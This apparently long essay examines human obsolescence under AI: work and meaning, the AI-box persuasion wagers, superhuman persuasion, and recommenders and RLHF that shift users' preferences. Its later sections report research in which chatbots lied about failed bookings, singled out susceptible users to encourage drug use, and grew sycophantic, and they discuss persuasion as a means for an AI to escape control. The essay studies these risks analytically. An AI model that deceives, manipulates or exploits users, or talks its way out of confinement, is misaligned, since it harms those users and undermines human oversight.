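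Scripter thinks the warehouse worker has lost autonomy more than achievement, since choosing a path between shelves was never much of an achievement. The example also shows that being needed is different from being in charge, because the company needs the worker's labor but he sets none of its aims. A shareholder who has never visited the warehouse can help to close it, and voters can change a health system without treating patients. So people could become unnecessary as workers and still decide what the work is for.

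Mishra's conclusion is stronger because it includes government among the things AI would do without people. The debate about gradual disempowerment centres on whether people could keep their authority once nobody depended on their labour. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?* summarises David Duvenaud's warning that AI could quietly outcompete people in every part of society.

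People can also keep authority only on paper. KunYuan, the founder of a small AI company in Singapore, describes a "human-at-the-end" who clicks to approve a decision after AI has defined the problem, screened the evidence and ranked the options. The records still show a person in charge. KunYuan does not measure how common this is, but the description fits the warnings in Anders and Joy, in which people lose influence by accepting better decisions than their own rather than having it taken by force.

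### Whether meaning depends on being needed

Good evidence supports the claim that losing a role can hurt people badly (premise 4). Scripter cites the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton, who studied "deaths of despair" in the United States. They argued that jobs supported the routines, marriages and communities of working-class life, and that losing these did more harm than losing the income. Their study was not about AI, and it looked at people who lost work in a society that still admires it. The findings may not carry over to a society in which hardly anyone works.

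Daniel Susskind, an economist, thinks the link between work and meaning depends on time, place and person. Jobs may supply meaning largely because people spend so much of their lives in them. If so, people who grew up without jobs would find it elsewhere. Scripter agrees that meaning depends on circumstances, and argues that this is why someone who has built her life around a job can't simply swap it for a hobby. Her projects and her idea of who she is took years to form. It would be little comfort to Joyce that a child born in 2060 may not miss having a job.

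Mishra's history also does not show that meaning needs scarcity. Nearly everyone who has ever lived has lived with scarcity, so anything people came to value, including music, would have developed alongside it whether or not it needed scarcity.

Danaher has given the fullest case for doing without work. In *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* (2017), he argued that there are good reasons to welcome the end of work, but that the technology that ends it could also threaten meaning in the rest of life. Danaher (2019) wrote in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* that work is "structurally bad", even for those who enjoy it, because it subjects people to arbitrary power and takes over their time and attention. He added that machines capable of abolishing dull jobs would also be able to take over scientific discovery and the relief of suffering, which are among the things people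 would most like to do with their freedom.

Danaher's earlier solution was for people to merge with technology and keep up. He came to think this was too uncertain and too likely to lead people straight back to work. Instead, he proposed that people withdraw into family, friendship and games. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as voluntarily overcoming unnecessary obstacles, and Danaher added that a game serves no larger purpose. The skills, friendships and frustrations within a game are still real. Master craftspeople find satisfaction in doing something well, and Danaher argues that they could do this better if they didn't have to sell the result.

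If Danaher is right, people can have meaningful lives without changing how anything important turns out, and premise 5 is false. In *Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work*, Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther accept that full automation would remove some sources of meaning but argue that enough would remain. They reject Danaher's solution of game-like lives.

Danaher's proposal is more troubling as an account of human control. He expects people without jobs to be freer, because employers and markets could no longer manipulate them through their need for money. He also hopes they will have more time for politics. Yet he argues that if self-driving cars prove safer, people will have a duty to stop driving, and that the same reasoning could apply in many other domains. It seems to apply to politics too, since if machines governed better than voters, voters would have a duty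 to let them govern. Whoever ran the machines would also have new ways to manipulate the people who depended on them for food, news and entertainment.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher best known for his work on the risks of superintelligence, imagines a "solved world" in which technology has met every practical need. Work loses its point in this world, and so do many leisure activities. Nobody has to exercise to stay healthy or study to acquire knowledge, because a machine can produce the same result directly. Bostrom asks what would still be worth doing.

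He answers in part that pleasure and rich experience would remain, as would activities that people do for their own sake. People could also adopt artificial purposes, as players do when they agree to the rules of a game. Some purposes would remain because they require a particular person. If Joyce promises her dying mother that she will tend the family grave herself, a robot gardener can't keep that promise for her, however well it does the work. Customs, friendships and other people's wishes can also give people reasons to do things themselves.

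This is an exception to premise 5, because someone in particular would still need Joyce. It mostly doesn't affect premise 3, because tending a grave has no effect on how society is run. Scripter notes that Bostrom also allows that unemployment might not do the damage it does today in a world where nobody had worked for a long time, but Joyce would have to live through the years before then.

### Chess after computers

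In May 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in a six-game match. Chess programs have since become so strong that a match against the best human player would be pointless. By Mishra's argument, chess should have been among the first human pursuits to lose their meaning.

Interest in chess grew instead, and the website Chess.com announced its hundred-millionth member in December 2022. The figure counts accounts, many of which are surely dormant, and the pandemic and a popular television series brought in many beginners. Still, these people took up the game a quarter of a century after machines had made human players unnecessary for finding good moves, and free engines had long been available to anyone with a phone.

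Chess also offers a rare test of the claim that optimisation makes outcomes uniform (premise 6). In correspondence chess, players have days to think about each move, and the international federation lets them consult engines. Nearly every game between strong players now ends in a draw. In over-the-board chess, where engines are banned, players still make mistakes, take risks and win. So Mishra is right about what happens when everyone uses a similar optimiser to pursue the same goal, but uniformity is much less likely when goals differ. A hospital that wants short waiting times and one that wants long consultations would get different plans from the same AI, as long as people still chose which goal to pursue.

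For some years, mixed teams like Vinge's, in which a person worked with a chess engine, could beat an engine alone. As the engines improved, the person had less and less to add.

Human chess survives because players can insist on human opponents and enforce the rule against engines. The rule is harmless because a missed checkmate doesn't endanger anyone. It would be close to monstrous for a hospital to endanger patients by banning good diagnostic software so that its doctors could feel useful. Chess was also never necessary in the way that farming or nursing is. Its survival shows that people can care deeply about an unnecessary activity, but not that they could find enough meaning in such activities alone.

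Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of the board game Go, lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later. He explained that even if he became the best human player, there was an entity he could not defeat.

### Changed minds and lost conditions

Lee could still play Go, and people would gladly have watched him, but his view of being the best had changed. Chess grandmasters have changed their minds too, in a happier way. They now learn from engines which positions are good, and some began to push their edge pawns more boldly after the program AlphaZero won by doing so. In both games, AI changed what people believed and valued, but the conditions for a meaningful life in the game remained.

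Writers on obsolescence often confuse the claim that AI would change people's minds with the claim that it would remove the conditions for meaning. Anders's story about T. is only about a change of mind. Mishra's argument is about conditions, and would apply even if everyone felt happy. Joy's essay includes both, because its kindly elite first leaves people with nothing to do and then treats them until they are content.

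Joyce could suffer either change without the other. Her evening with the assistant changed how she saw her job, but the work itself hadn't changed, and the nurses still needed their pay. Suppose instead that the hospital's software takes over the payroll completely, but her manager keeps her on to approve each month's file. Nobody reads her approvals, and the software would correct any mistake she made. The assistant thanks her warmly and tells her how many families depend on her, and she goes home satisfied.

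The first Joyce might well pass the endorsement test. The second would probably feel cheated if she learned that her approvals did nothing, but she has no reason to ask, and a job satisfaction survey would show her as thriving.

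## The argument that a superintelligence could out-persuade anyone, 2002 to 2026

Weizenbaum's users confided in a program that understood nothing. That left open what a program that understood a great deal could do to them. Many people who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, expect it to be an extraordinary persuader. They seldom set out the argument in full, but it needs four premises:

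1. Persuasion is a skill. Some people are reliably better at it than others.
2. The skill improves with intelligence, with information about the audience, and with practice.
3. The best human persuaders are not at the limit of what is possible.
4. A superintelligence would have far more intelligence, information and practice than any human persuader.

A superintelligence would therefore persuade people far better than any human can, but it could still fail to talk a devout Catholic into atheism. The debate began with a much bolder claim.

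### Wagers about a confined AI

In the early 2000s, people who discussed the dangers of advanced AI often proposed keeping it in sealed hardware, with only a text channel to its makers, until they were sure it was safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, thought this would fail because the AI would talk somebody into releasing it. He argued that it could "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". Others told him they couldn't imagine anything a machine could type that would change their minds.

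Yudkowsky offered to play the AI himself. In March 2002 he played against Nathan Russell, who would receive $10 if he kept the AI confined for the whole session. In July he played against David McFadzean for $20. Both men let him out. The players had agreed to reveal only the outcome, and the conversations remain unpublished. *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002) adds that the second game took about four hours. His later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* reports three more games, against people who had offered thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped playing.

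Hal Finney, a member of the same mailing list, inferred from the first two games that a superintelligence should be "far more able to convince people". His inference combines most of the four-premise argument into one step. But three wins in five games by one man are weak evidence for it, and Yudkowsky himself called the results strictly anecdotal. The first two gatekeepers also stood to lose only the price of a lunch, and all the gatekeepers knew that nothing dangerous would get out.

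The games are better evidence that people can't reliably predict what would change their minds. Yudkowsky argued that when someone can't think of a convincing argument, it only means they haven't found one yet. He was right, but their failure to find one doesn't show that one exists either.

He joked in 2002 that he didn't want anyone else to know the "human root password", as if some phrase could unlock a person the way a password unlocks a computer. In the later essay he wrote that he had used no special trick. Defenders of the argument have also mostly dropped the idea of such a phrase.

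### From social manipulation to superhuman persuasion

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom listed six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI seeking control of the world. One was social manipulation, which covers modelling people's psychology, manipulating them and using rhetoric. *Superintelligence 8*, a guide for an online reading group, summarises the uses of this skill as escaping human control, winning support and encouraging people to act as the AI wished.

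Bostrom held that an AI would have a superpower only if its ability substantially exceeded that of the rest of civilisation combined. In persuasion, that would mean outdoing every political party, church and advertising agency at once, along with any AI working for them. He also thought an AI that was good enough at AI research could build the social skills it lacked, so it might not have to learn persuasion by persuading people.

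The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large one in power. Bostrom had compared the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse, and Davis asked whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. An elephant's far bigger brain gives it no special influence over mice.

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to some very strange outcomes. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, pairs this prediction with an October 2026 post in which Elon Musk expected super-persuasive machines to overwhelm many people, possibly including himself. Altman's prediction is more worrying in practice because, if he is right,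 premise 4 doesn't need a superintelligence, and the danger could arrive while AI is still worse than people at many other things.

In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026), who writes for the research organisation Forethought, defines "superhuman" by sorting persuaders into rough tiers. The lowest tier is the median human. The next is the median professional at their own task, such as a salesperson making a sale or a diplomat negotiating. The peak human tier includes people like Zhou Enlai in diplomacy and Bill Clinton in face-to-face political conversation. A superhuman persuader would be meaningfully better than these people in several important ways.

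This definition doesn't require hypnosis, or a sequence of words that hijacks the brain as malicious code hijacks a program. Linch asks readers to imagine something substantially better than Clinton at politics, Muhammad at founding a religious movement and Altman at corporate politics. Even an AI that only equalled the best human in each field would have a range of skills that no human has had.

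On this scale, Linch places the AI systems of mid-2026 between the professional and peak tiers in laboratory conversations, but only between the median human and the median professional outside the laboratory.

### Whether the best humans are near the limit

Premise 3 is hard to establish because the only persuaders anyone has studied at length are human. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, prompted a doubt based on evolution. People who could win others over probably had more allies and more children, so natural selection has been improving human persuasion, but not algebra, for a very long time. On this view, superhuman mathematics should arrive long before superhuman persuasion, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's prediction. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) raise the related doubt that AI may have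 little to add to persuasion because whole industries have spent generations refining it.

Both points show that humans are good at persuasion given their limits. But a salesman has one brain, talks to one customer at a time and can't read every study of the product mid-conversation. Natural selection also favored listeners who resisted bad advice, so it doesn't follow that human speakers became nearly as persuasive as possible.

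There is also a mathematical reason to expect more computing power to help. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, studies a persuader who has a collection of true facts and chooses which to reveal. The listener believes each fact and updates by the rules of probability. If *E* is the claim and *p* is the level of confidence the persuader wants, the problem is to find a selection *R* of the facts for which

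P(*E* | *R*) ≥ *p*.

Choosing which facts to reveal is hard because one fact can change what another means. If a surgeon loses more patients than her colleagues, that counts against her until the listener learns that she takes the most desperate cases. So the persuader can't score each fact separately and reveal the ones with high scores. With 30 facts, there are more than a billion possible selections. Wojtowicz proves that the problem is NP-complete, which means that anyone can quickly check whether a selection works, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. This difficulty may be why people accept arguments they could in principle have worked out themselves from public information.

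The proof also gives sceptics some support. If a persuader has to try every selection of facts, a thousand times more computing power lets it handle only about ten more facts. Many real cases are much easier than the worst case, so a clever machine would often do better, but intelligence doesn't eliminate the difficulty. A suspicious person would also ask why the persuader chose these facts and left out others, which the listener in Wojtowicz's proof never does.

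Some evidence now bears directly on premise 3. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI changed minds more than champion debaters did, but only tied with them when it had to write at human length and speed. The AI could say more than the debaters could, but it is much less clear that it argued any better.

Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, had already looked at earlier trials and saw no "Words of Power" in the results. He thinks language models persuade as people do, with evidence and arguments. If they disrupt anything, he expects it to be because they can hold so many conversations. Linch would agree that there are no magic words. Their remaining disagreement is partly about what the word "superhuman" means, since most people would apply it to a debater who could make three times as many points in 15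 minutes, even if each point was ordinary.

### Honest persuasion as a lower bound

In *Persuasion as Market Making*, Binder (2026) defends the argument without relying on any psychological technique. The easiest way to persuade someone to do something is to find an action that is in their interest and show them true evidence that it is. An AI could be superhumanly good at finding actions that benefit both the person and the AI, or whoever deploys it. Honest persuasion therefore sets a lower bound on the AI's persuasive power, whatever trickery might add.

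Binder compares such a persuader to a market maker, a trader who stands ready to buy and sell shares at any time. In an invented example, a seller needs cash today and would accept as little as $9.90 for a share, but a buyer who would pay up to $10.10 won't turn up until tomorrow. The market maker buys the share for $9.98 and sells it the next day for $10.02. The seller gets 8 cents more than her minimum, the buyer pays 8 cents less than his maximum, and the market maker earns 4 cents for holding the share overnight and bearing the risk that its price falls. Both the seller and the buyer are better off, though it looks as if the market maker has talked them into giving up money for nothing.

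Binder's main example comes from Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson, which describes Johnson doing something similar in the US Senate. The Senate handed out committee seats largely by seniority, and many senators sat on committees they didn't much want. Johnson, as Democratic leader, treated all 203 seats as possible trades. Suppose one senator values his agriculture seat at 3 points and would value a finance seat at 8, while a colleague values her finance seat at 4 and would value agriculture at 9. If they swap, each gains 5 points, and both know they owe it to Johnson. Many senators dealt with Johnson even though they disliked and distrusted him.

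There are 20,503 ways to pick two seats out of 203, and nearly 1.4 million ways to pick three. Johnson could have considered only a small fraction of them. An AI could consider them all and would find better deals than he did. It would not need to be eloquent, because it could just tell both people that they would prefer the deal.

Suppose an AI service that always tells the truth arranges deals of every kind for a million people, including Joyce. It creates $100 of value a year for each of them, of which they keep $95 and the service takes $5. The service earns $5 million a year, and a million people have learned that its advice is worth taking. Suppose also that each of them would pay $300 a year not to live under anything with so much influence. If Joyce refuses to use the service, she loses $95 and it shrinks by a millionth, which is worth a small fraction of a cent to her. So she signs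 up, as does everybody else, and each of them ends up $205 a year worse off than if nobody had.

Binder recognises that a competitor might offer the same deals for $1. That would reduce what any one service earns but also give Joyce more reason to rely on such a service. Binder doubts that competition would stay even, because a smarter AI would find better trades and could use the proceeds to pull further ahead.

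This is a strong argument about what people would do, but a weaker one about what they would believe or value. Johnson's senators wanted the same things after the swap as before it, and where no mutually beneficial deal exists, the lower bound is zero. Johnson also held an office that let him deliver what he promised, and a chatbot would first have to acquire one. The case still matters for human control, because everyone in it sets their aims by their own judgement, yet the group gets an outcome that its members would have given something up to avoid.

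### Listeners who are on their guard

Binder's AI needs people to believe its evidence, but the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks people are much harder to convince than is commonly assumed. In *Not Born Yesterday* he argues that a species whose members believed whatever they were told would soon have stopped listening to each other, because liars would have exploited them. People therefore check a message against what they already believe, look for good arguments, and consider whether the speaker is well informed, has their interests at heart and will answer for mistakes. Mercier thinks this is why propaganda and advertising mostly fail, and that many false beliefs that do spread have little effect on what people do.

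This is a good objection to the claim Yudkowsky defended in 2002. A gatekeeper facing an unfamiliar machine with an obvious motive has good reason to be suspicious, and it would be odd if the right paragraph could remove that suspicion. The objection also challenges premise 2, since being cleverer gains a speaker little if listeners trust clever speakers less.

It is a much weaker objection to Binder. In a passage that Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* quotes, Mercier says that changing a resistant mind takes trust built up carefully over a long time, clearly demonstrated expertise, and sound arguments. A superintelligence could have all three. If Joyce's assistant has been right about her taxes, her pension and her mother's prescriptions for three years, she isn't gullible to believe it about her manager. But she can't check the manager's motives, so her well-founded trust would also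 lead her to believe a lie about them. The reviewer thinks Mercier underestimates this sort of self-interested deception. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that people could hardly tell which persuaders were giving them false information.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* makes a sensible case that a powerful AI could persuade most people of something slightly crazy, such as that a long-standing adviser is secretly working against them. It adds that an AI probably could not convince people that 1 + 1 = 3, and probably would not need to.

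Beliefs that rest on identity are harder to change. Suppose Joyce's brother is certain that a rival football club bribes referees. He has believed this since school, and he shares the belief with the friends he watches every match with. Good evidence that the referees are honest would not replace those evenings. To change his mind, an AI would have to change whom he spends time with or how he sees himself. Religious founders have done this to very large numbers of people, but it usually takes years and a community of other converts. There is little reason to think that greater skill at argument would speed it up much.

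### Attention, rivals and slow feedback

A persuader also needs people to listen. Tadepalli points out that people in experiments have volunteered to sit through a long conversation, while a canvasser at the door may have only a few seconds. He cites a 2026 campaign in which only 1.7 percent of targeted voters replied to its chatbot. If a conversation moves each person who replies by 10 points on a 100-point scale, the average target moves by 0.17 points. Making the chatbot twice as persuasive would raise this average to 0.34 points. Getting 10 percent of targets to reply instead would raise it to 1 point.

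So even if premises 1 to 4 are all true, a superhuman persuader could still change very little. This objection is most convincing for political messages from strangers. It hardly applies to assistants, because hundreds of millions of people choose to start a conversation with one every week. Binder expects this advantage to grow, since people return to whatever solves their problems and tell it more about themselves each time.

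A persuader with everyone's attention may still have opponents. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* reports a friend's view that power is mostly an efficient market, in which people notice a new tactic and push back. The post replies that some historical figures took over countries anyway, and that an AI could help several promising humans at once. The friend is probably right about contests between well-matched sides. If both parties in an election have equally good AI, voters will hear better arguments from each, and the result may be close to what it would have been without AI.

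But persuaders cancel out only if they want opposite things. Two rival assistants may disagree about which phone Joyce should buy, but both companies would like her to keep asking an assistant, and it isn't obvious who would pay to argue that she should stop. Hackenburg and colleagues add that when both sides of a dispute rent the same few models, the companies that build those models can favor one side by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

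Premise 2 relies on practice, which requires feedback. A chess program can play millions of games and gets each result immediately, whereas a political strategist gets one election every few years and can't tell which speech won it. Tadepalli classes persuasion as a "fuzzy" task, one where it is hard to check whether an attempt has succeeded. A developer could train a model on surveys taken straight after a conversation, but the model would then learn to change the answers people give right afterwards. In the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the change had disappeared some months later.

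Slow feedback is a good reason to doubt Altman's timing, but it gives little reason to expect a permanent limit. Johnson had slow feedback too, and he managed with one person's memory and the senators he dealt with in a single career. A system that could compare millions of long relationships would have far more to learn from. It might also need less practice than people do, if Bostrom is right that other abilities can produce social ones.

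### What a ceiling would look like

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) raises the possibility of hard psychological limits on how far anyone can persuade people, but does not settle the question. Several findings would be evidence of such limits.

The simplest evidence of a limit to persuasion would be a plateau. If new models kept improving at other difficult work but became no better at changing people's opinions, and models from different companies settled at about the same level of persuasiveness, the limit would probably lie in the listeners. Researchers would first have to rule out a flaw in the measurement, because someone who already rates a policy at 90 out of 100 can move up by only 10.

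A more revealing test would repeat the contest at human length and speed with each new generation of models. The AI of 2026 tied with coached champion debaters under those conditions. If much more intelligent systems also only tied, the best humans would already be about as persuasive per sentence as anyone can be, and premise 3 would be false for this kind of conversation. If the newer systems won, it would be possible to be more persuasive than the best humans, and the amount of text an AI produces would no longer explain its advantage.

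Reading speed limits how much more persuasive an AI can become by saying more. In those trials the AI wrote about 125 words per minute of conversation, and adults read roughly 240, so it could not quite have doubled its output before its readers fell behind. Doubling the number of factual claims was associated with a gain in persuasion of very roughly two and a half points. A persuader that could improve only by saying more would therefore soon reach its limit, at least in a short text conversation. Repeated conversations over months might overcome this limit, but a trial in which the tenth conversation had no effect beyond that of the ninth would be good evidence that they don't.

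Disappointing election results are weaker evidence of a limit, because they may only show that campaigns used AI badly or that nobody was listening. The limit may also differ from person to person. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) followed 770 people through structured conversations with four leading models, and concluded that the models could persuade only psychologically susceptible people, partly through their trust in AI. The best evidence of a limit would be the same people resisting each new model. If they gave way as the models improved, their earlier resistance would have shown only that the older models weren't good enough.

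## Learning systems that change the preferences they are meant to serve, 2016 to 2026

A recommender is a program that chooses which posts or videos each person sees. Unlike a superhuman persuader, which would be trying to change somebody's mind, it only has to show people things they will respond to. Twitter introduced a recommender in 2016. Before then, it showed people the newest posts first.

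In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It could raise its score by making better predictions, or by making its readers easier to predict, for which it could narrow their interests or drive away people whose tastes are hard to guess. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is the paper's term for a change that a system causes in its own data. Such a change can be welcome, as when a good collision alarm makes collisions rarer.

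### Reward, horizon and a user who can change

The reward is the number that training pushes a system to increase. For a recommender, it is usually a measure of engagement, such as clicks or viewing time, which is only a rough guide to what people want. A Stanford-led study of X (formerly Twitter) found that the feed treats outrage as a sign of interest (Stanford HAI, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You*, 2026). The time horizon is how far ahead the system counts reward. The user's state is everything about her that affects how she rates what the system gives her, including her preferences, beliefs and mood.

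Most training methods treat people's preferences as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. They start from a standard model in which a system repeatedly observes a situation, acts and receives a reward. They then add the user's state, θ, which the system's actions can alter. The same action can earn one reward from a user in one state and a different reward once her state has changed. In simplified form, the total over ten sessions is

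R(a₁; θ₁) + R(a₂; θ₂) + … + R(a₁₀; θ₁₀),

where a₁ is what the system shows in the first session and θ₁ is the user's state at the time.

Suppose Joyce opens a video app on ten evenings. She likes films about restoring old furniture and rates her satisfaction with each evening of them at 0.6. The app could instead show her clips of strangers quarrelling. She rates these at 0.3 for the first three evenings, but by the fourth she has come to like them and rates them at 0.9.

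- Furniture: 10 × 0.6 = 6.0
- Quarrels: (3 × 0.3) + (7 × 0.9) = 7.2

A system that plans over all ten sessions will show the quarrels. A system that maximises each session separately picks furniture on the first evening, because 0.6 is higher than 0.3, and makes the same choice every evening after that. Neither system needs a goal about Joyce's tastes to behave this way.

A longer horizon favors changing her because the loss is fixed while the gain keeps growing. Three evenings of clips she doesn't much like lower her satisfaction by 0.9 in total, and each later evening raises it by 0.3, so the two plans are level after six sessions and the plan with the quarrels is ahead from the seventh. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a user with two possible states, where the change is certain to work and can't be undone. If the average reward after the change is higher than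 the best average without it, the best plan over a long enough horizon always includes the change.

A short horizon does not reliably solve the problem. Clickbait raises engagement today but loses readers' trust later, so a system that optimizes only for today's engagement will promote it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. A very short horizon also rules out useful influence that takes time, such as teaching someone a difficult idea.

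### Short-sighted systems that behave as if they plan

Krueger and colleagues also showed that a system can act on long-term incentives even when it is designed to ignore them. In one test, a program played a repeated game against its own previous move. Defecting always earned half a point more in the current round but lowered the next round's reward by a full point. The program was set to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should have learned to defect.

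Ordinary training mostly produced defectors. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to cooperate raised their own later scores, so the procedure copied them and cooperation spread. Cooperation sometimes emerged without this selection. With a simple method called Q-learning, three of five runs settled on cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time.

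They found a similar pattern in a simulated news site. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made readers' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60 percent of the time, which suggests that weaker ones could not exploit the chance to shift readers' interests. The simulation can't show how much real readers change, because the researchers programmed the simulated ones to grow more interested in whatever appeared at the top of the page.

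Rotating the learners between separate copies of their environment, so that none benefited from changes it had made, largely solved the problem in the simple games. It did not work well in the news simulation.

Ordinary product testing selects in a similar way. Even if Joyce's app uses only recommenders that optimise for a single evening, the company could still end up with the one that shows quarrels by keeping whichever version retains the most subscribers over a month.

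### Whose preferences should count

So far the quarrels have won because each session counted according to Joyce's tastes at the time. Other rules give other answers.

| Preferences that count | Furniture | Quarrels | Preferred plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial: her tastes on the first evening | 6.0 | 3.0 | Furniture |
| Current: her tastes on each evening | 6.0 | 7.2 | Quarrels |
| Final: her tastes after the last evening | 6.0 | 9.0 | Quarrels |
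| Endorsed: the tastes she would stand by on reflection | Unknown | Unknown | Depends on Joyce |

The facts are the same in every row. Ten evenings of quarrels are worth only 0.3 each by her original tastes. By her final tastes they are worth 0.9 each, including the three she didn't enjoy at the time.

Carroll and colleagues found, for each of these rules, a case in which it goes wrong. Their example against counting current preferences is a user who does not want to see conspiracy theories. The first exposure scores −100 but turns him into a believer, and each later exposure scores +100. Converting him is therefore the best plan over any horizon longer than two steps. Counting final preferences is worse, because it ignores his earlier objections, which makes converting him the best plan even over a single step.

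Serving people's initial preferences can keep them from changing, though it looks safer. A therapy chatbot that learns what a client wants at the outset may go on encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that he would otherwise have come to question. Serving initial preferences can also change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate living as one. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he becomes.

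Using endorsed preferences comes closest to testing whether Joyce would accept the influence if she saw how it worked. But someone has to decide which of her possible selves must endorse it, and her ratings don't determine that choice. Suppose the app shows string quartets instead of quarrels, and she again gives them 0.3 for three evenings and 0.9 afterwards. The arithmetic is the same, but many people would call this an education. The model also can't directly represent people's wishes about how their own preferences should change, which Carroll and colleagues list as a limitation.

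They propose a more cautious rule, under which a system may influence someone only if every self that person could become would prefer the result to having no system at all. For the man and the conspiracy theories, the rule permits only leaving him alone. For Joyce, it depends on what she would do without the app. If she would otherwise spend the evening on something worth 0.5 to her, the rule forbids the quarrels, because her original self gets 3.0 from them instead of 5.0. If she would otherwise stare at the wall, which is worth zero to her, the rule can allow them, and with them the change that made the example troubling.

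Carroll and colleagues still think acceptable compromises are possible, since people help friends whose tastes change without a theory of whose tastes count. That is fair, but someone helping a friend can usually ask what the friend wants, and usually has no stake in the answer. In practice, companies choose which preferences count when they choose what to measure. Recommenders that plan ahead come closest to using current preferences. The usual way of training chatbots is closer to using final preferences, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

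### How approval turns into sycophancy

That method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People pick which of two answers they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts those choices. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

The usual formula for the reward model, called Bradley-Terry, says that the probability of choosing answer A over answer B is

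1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Suppose two answers are equally good, except that one agrees with the user, and raters pick that one 60 percent of the time. The formula then gives the agreeable answer a score about 0.41 higher, although it is no more accurate.

The next stage can turn this mild bias into a strong one. In a common version, training multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^(0.41/β), where β measures how strongly the training holds the chatbot to its earlier behaviour. With β at 0.2, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.6, so a chatbot that used to agree half the time would agree about 88 percent of the time, even though raters preferred the agreeable answer only 60 percent of the time.

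*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a general condition under which training makes a chatbot more sycophantic. To a first approximation, this happens when answers that endorse the user's belief score higher on average than answers that don't. In computational experiments, such gaps were common, and behaviour drifted in every configuration. The paper's remedy is to subtract a penalty for agreement from the score, just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing.

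Checking whether raters agree won't necessarily reveal the bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may share the same errors. It is also unclear how much sycophancy comes from this training and how much comes from the text chatbots first learn from.

A sycophantic chatbot can earn approval without changing the user's opinion by repeating it back to them, though hearing it repeated may well make them surer of it.

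### When training finds the susceptible users

Chatbot companies can also train on approval from ordinary users, such as a thumbs-up. This is cheaper than paying raters, but it gives the system more to exploit, because a chatbot may have a good deal of information about its user and generally has none about a paid rater.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small chatbot that had already been through safety training and repeatedly retrained it based on which conversations earned approval from users played by other AI models. In one setting, the chatbot was supposed to book tickets, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the error. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another, users were wondering whether to try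 something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of these simulated users went ahead.

The most worrying result came from conversations resembling therapy. The researchers made only 2 percent of the simulated users likely to reward the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as drug use. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background information and encouraged the behaviour, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It did this even when the background information did not describe them as gullible.

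Ordinary tests would probably miss this harm, because the chatbot trained with users of whom 2 percent were susceptible scored no worse than the original on standard measures of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the data. The researchers also used another AI model to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about the ticket, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

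No real person took part in the experiments. Williams and colleagues also admit that one of their settings was unrealistic, because simulated users who took the harmful action had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users would reward bad advice, which is plausible. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led chatbots to mislead human raters on factual and coding questions.

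The experiment is weaker evidence about slow changes of taste like Joyce's, because conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not rise significantly further. They therefore showed that a system can learn which people to exploit, but not that it can learn to make people more vulnerable.

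### What happens when researchers change the feed

Experiments on social media can show how much real people change. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to one that showed the newest posts first. George Washington University's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Related experiments that removed reshared posts, or showed people less from like-minded sources, also found no effect on attitudes.

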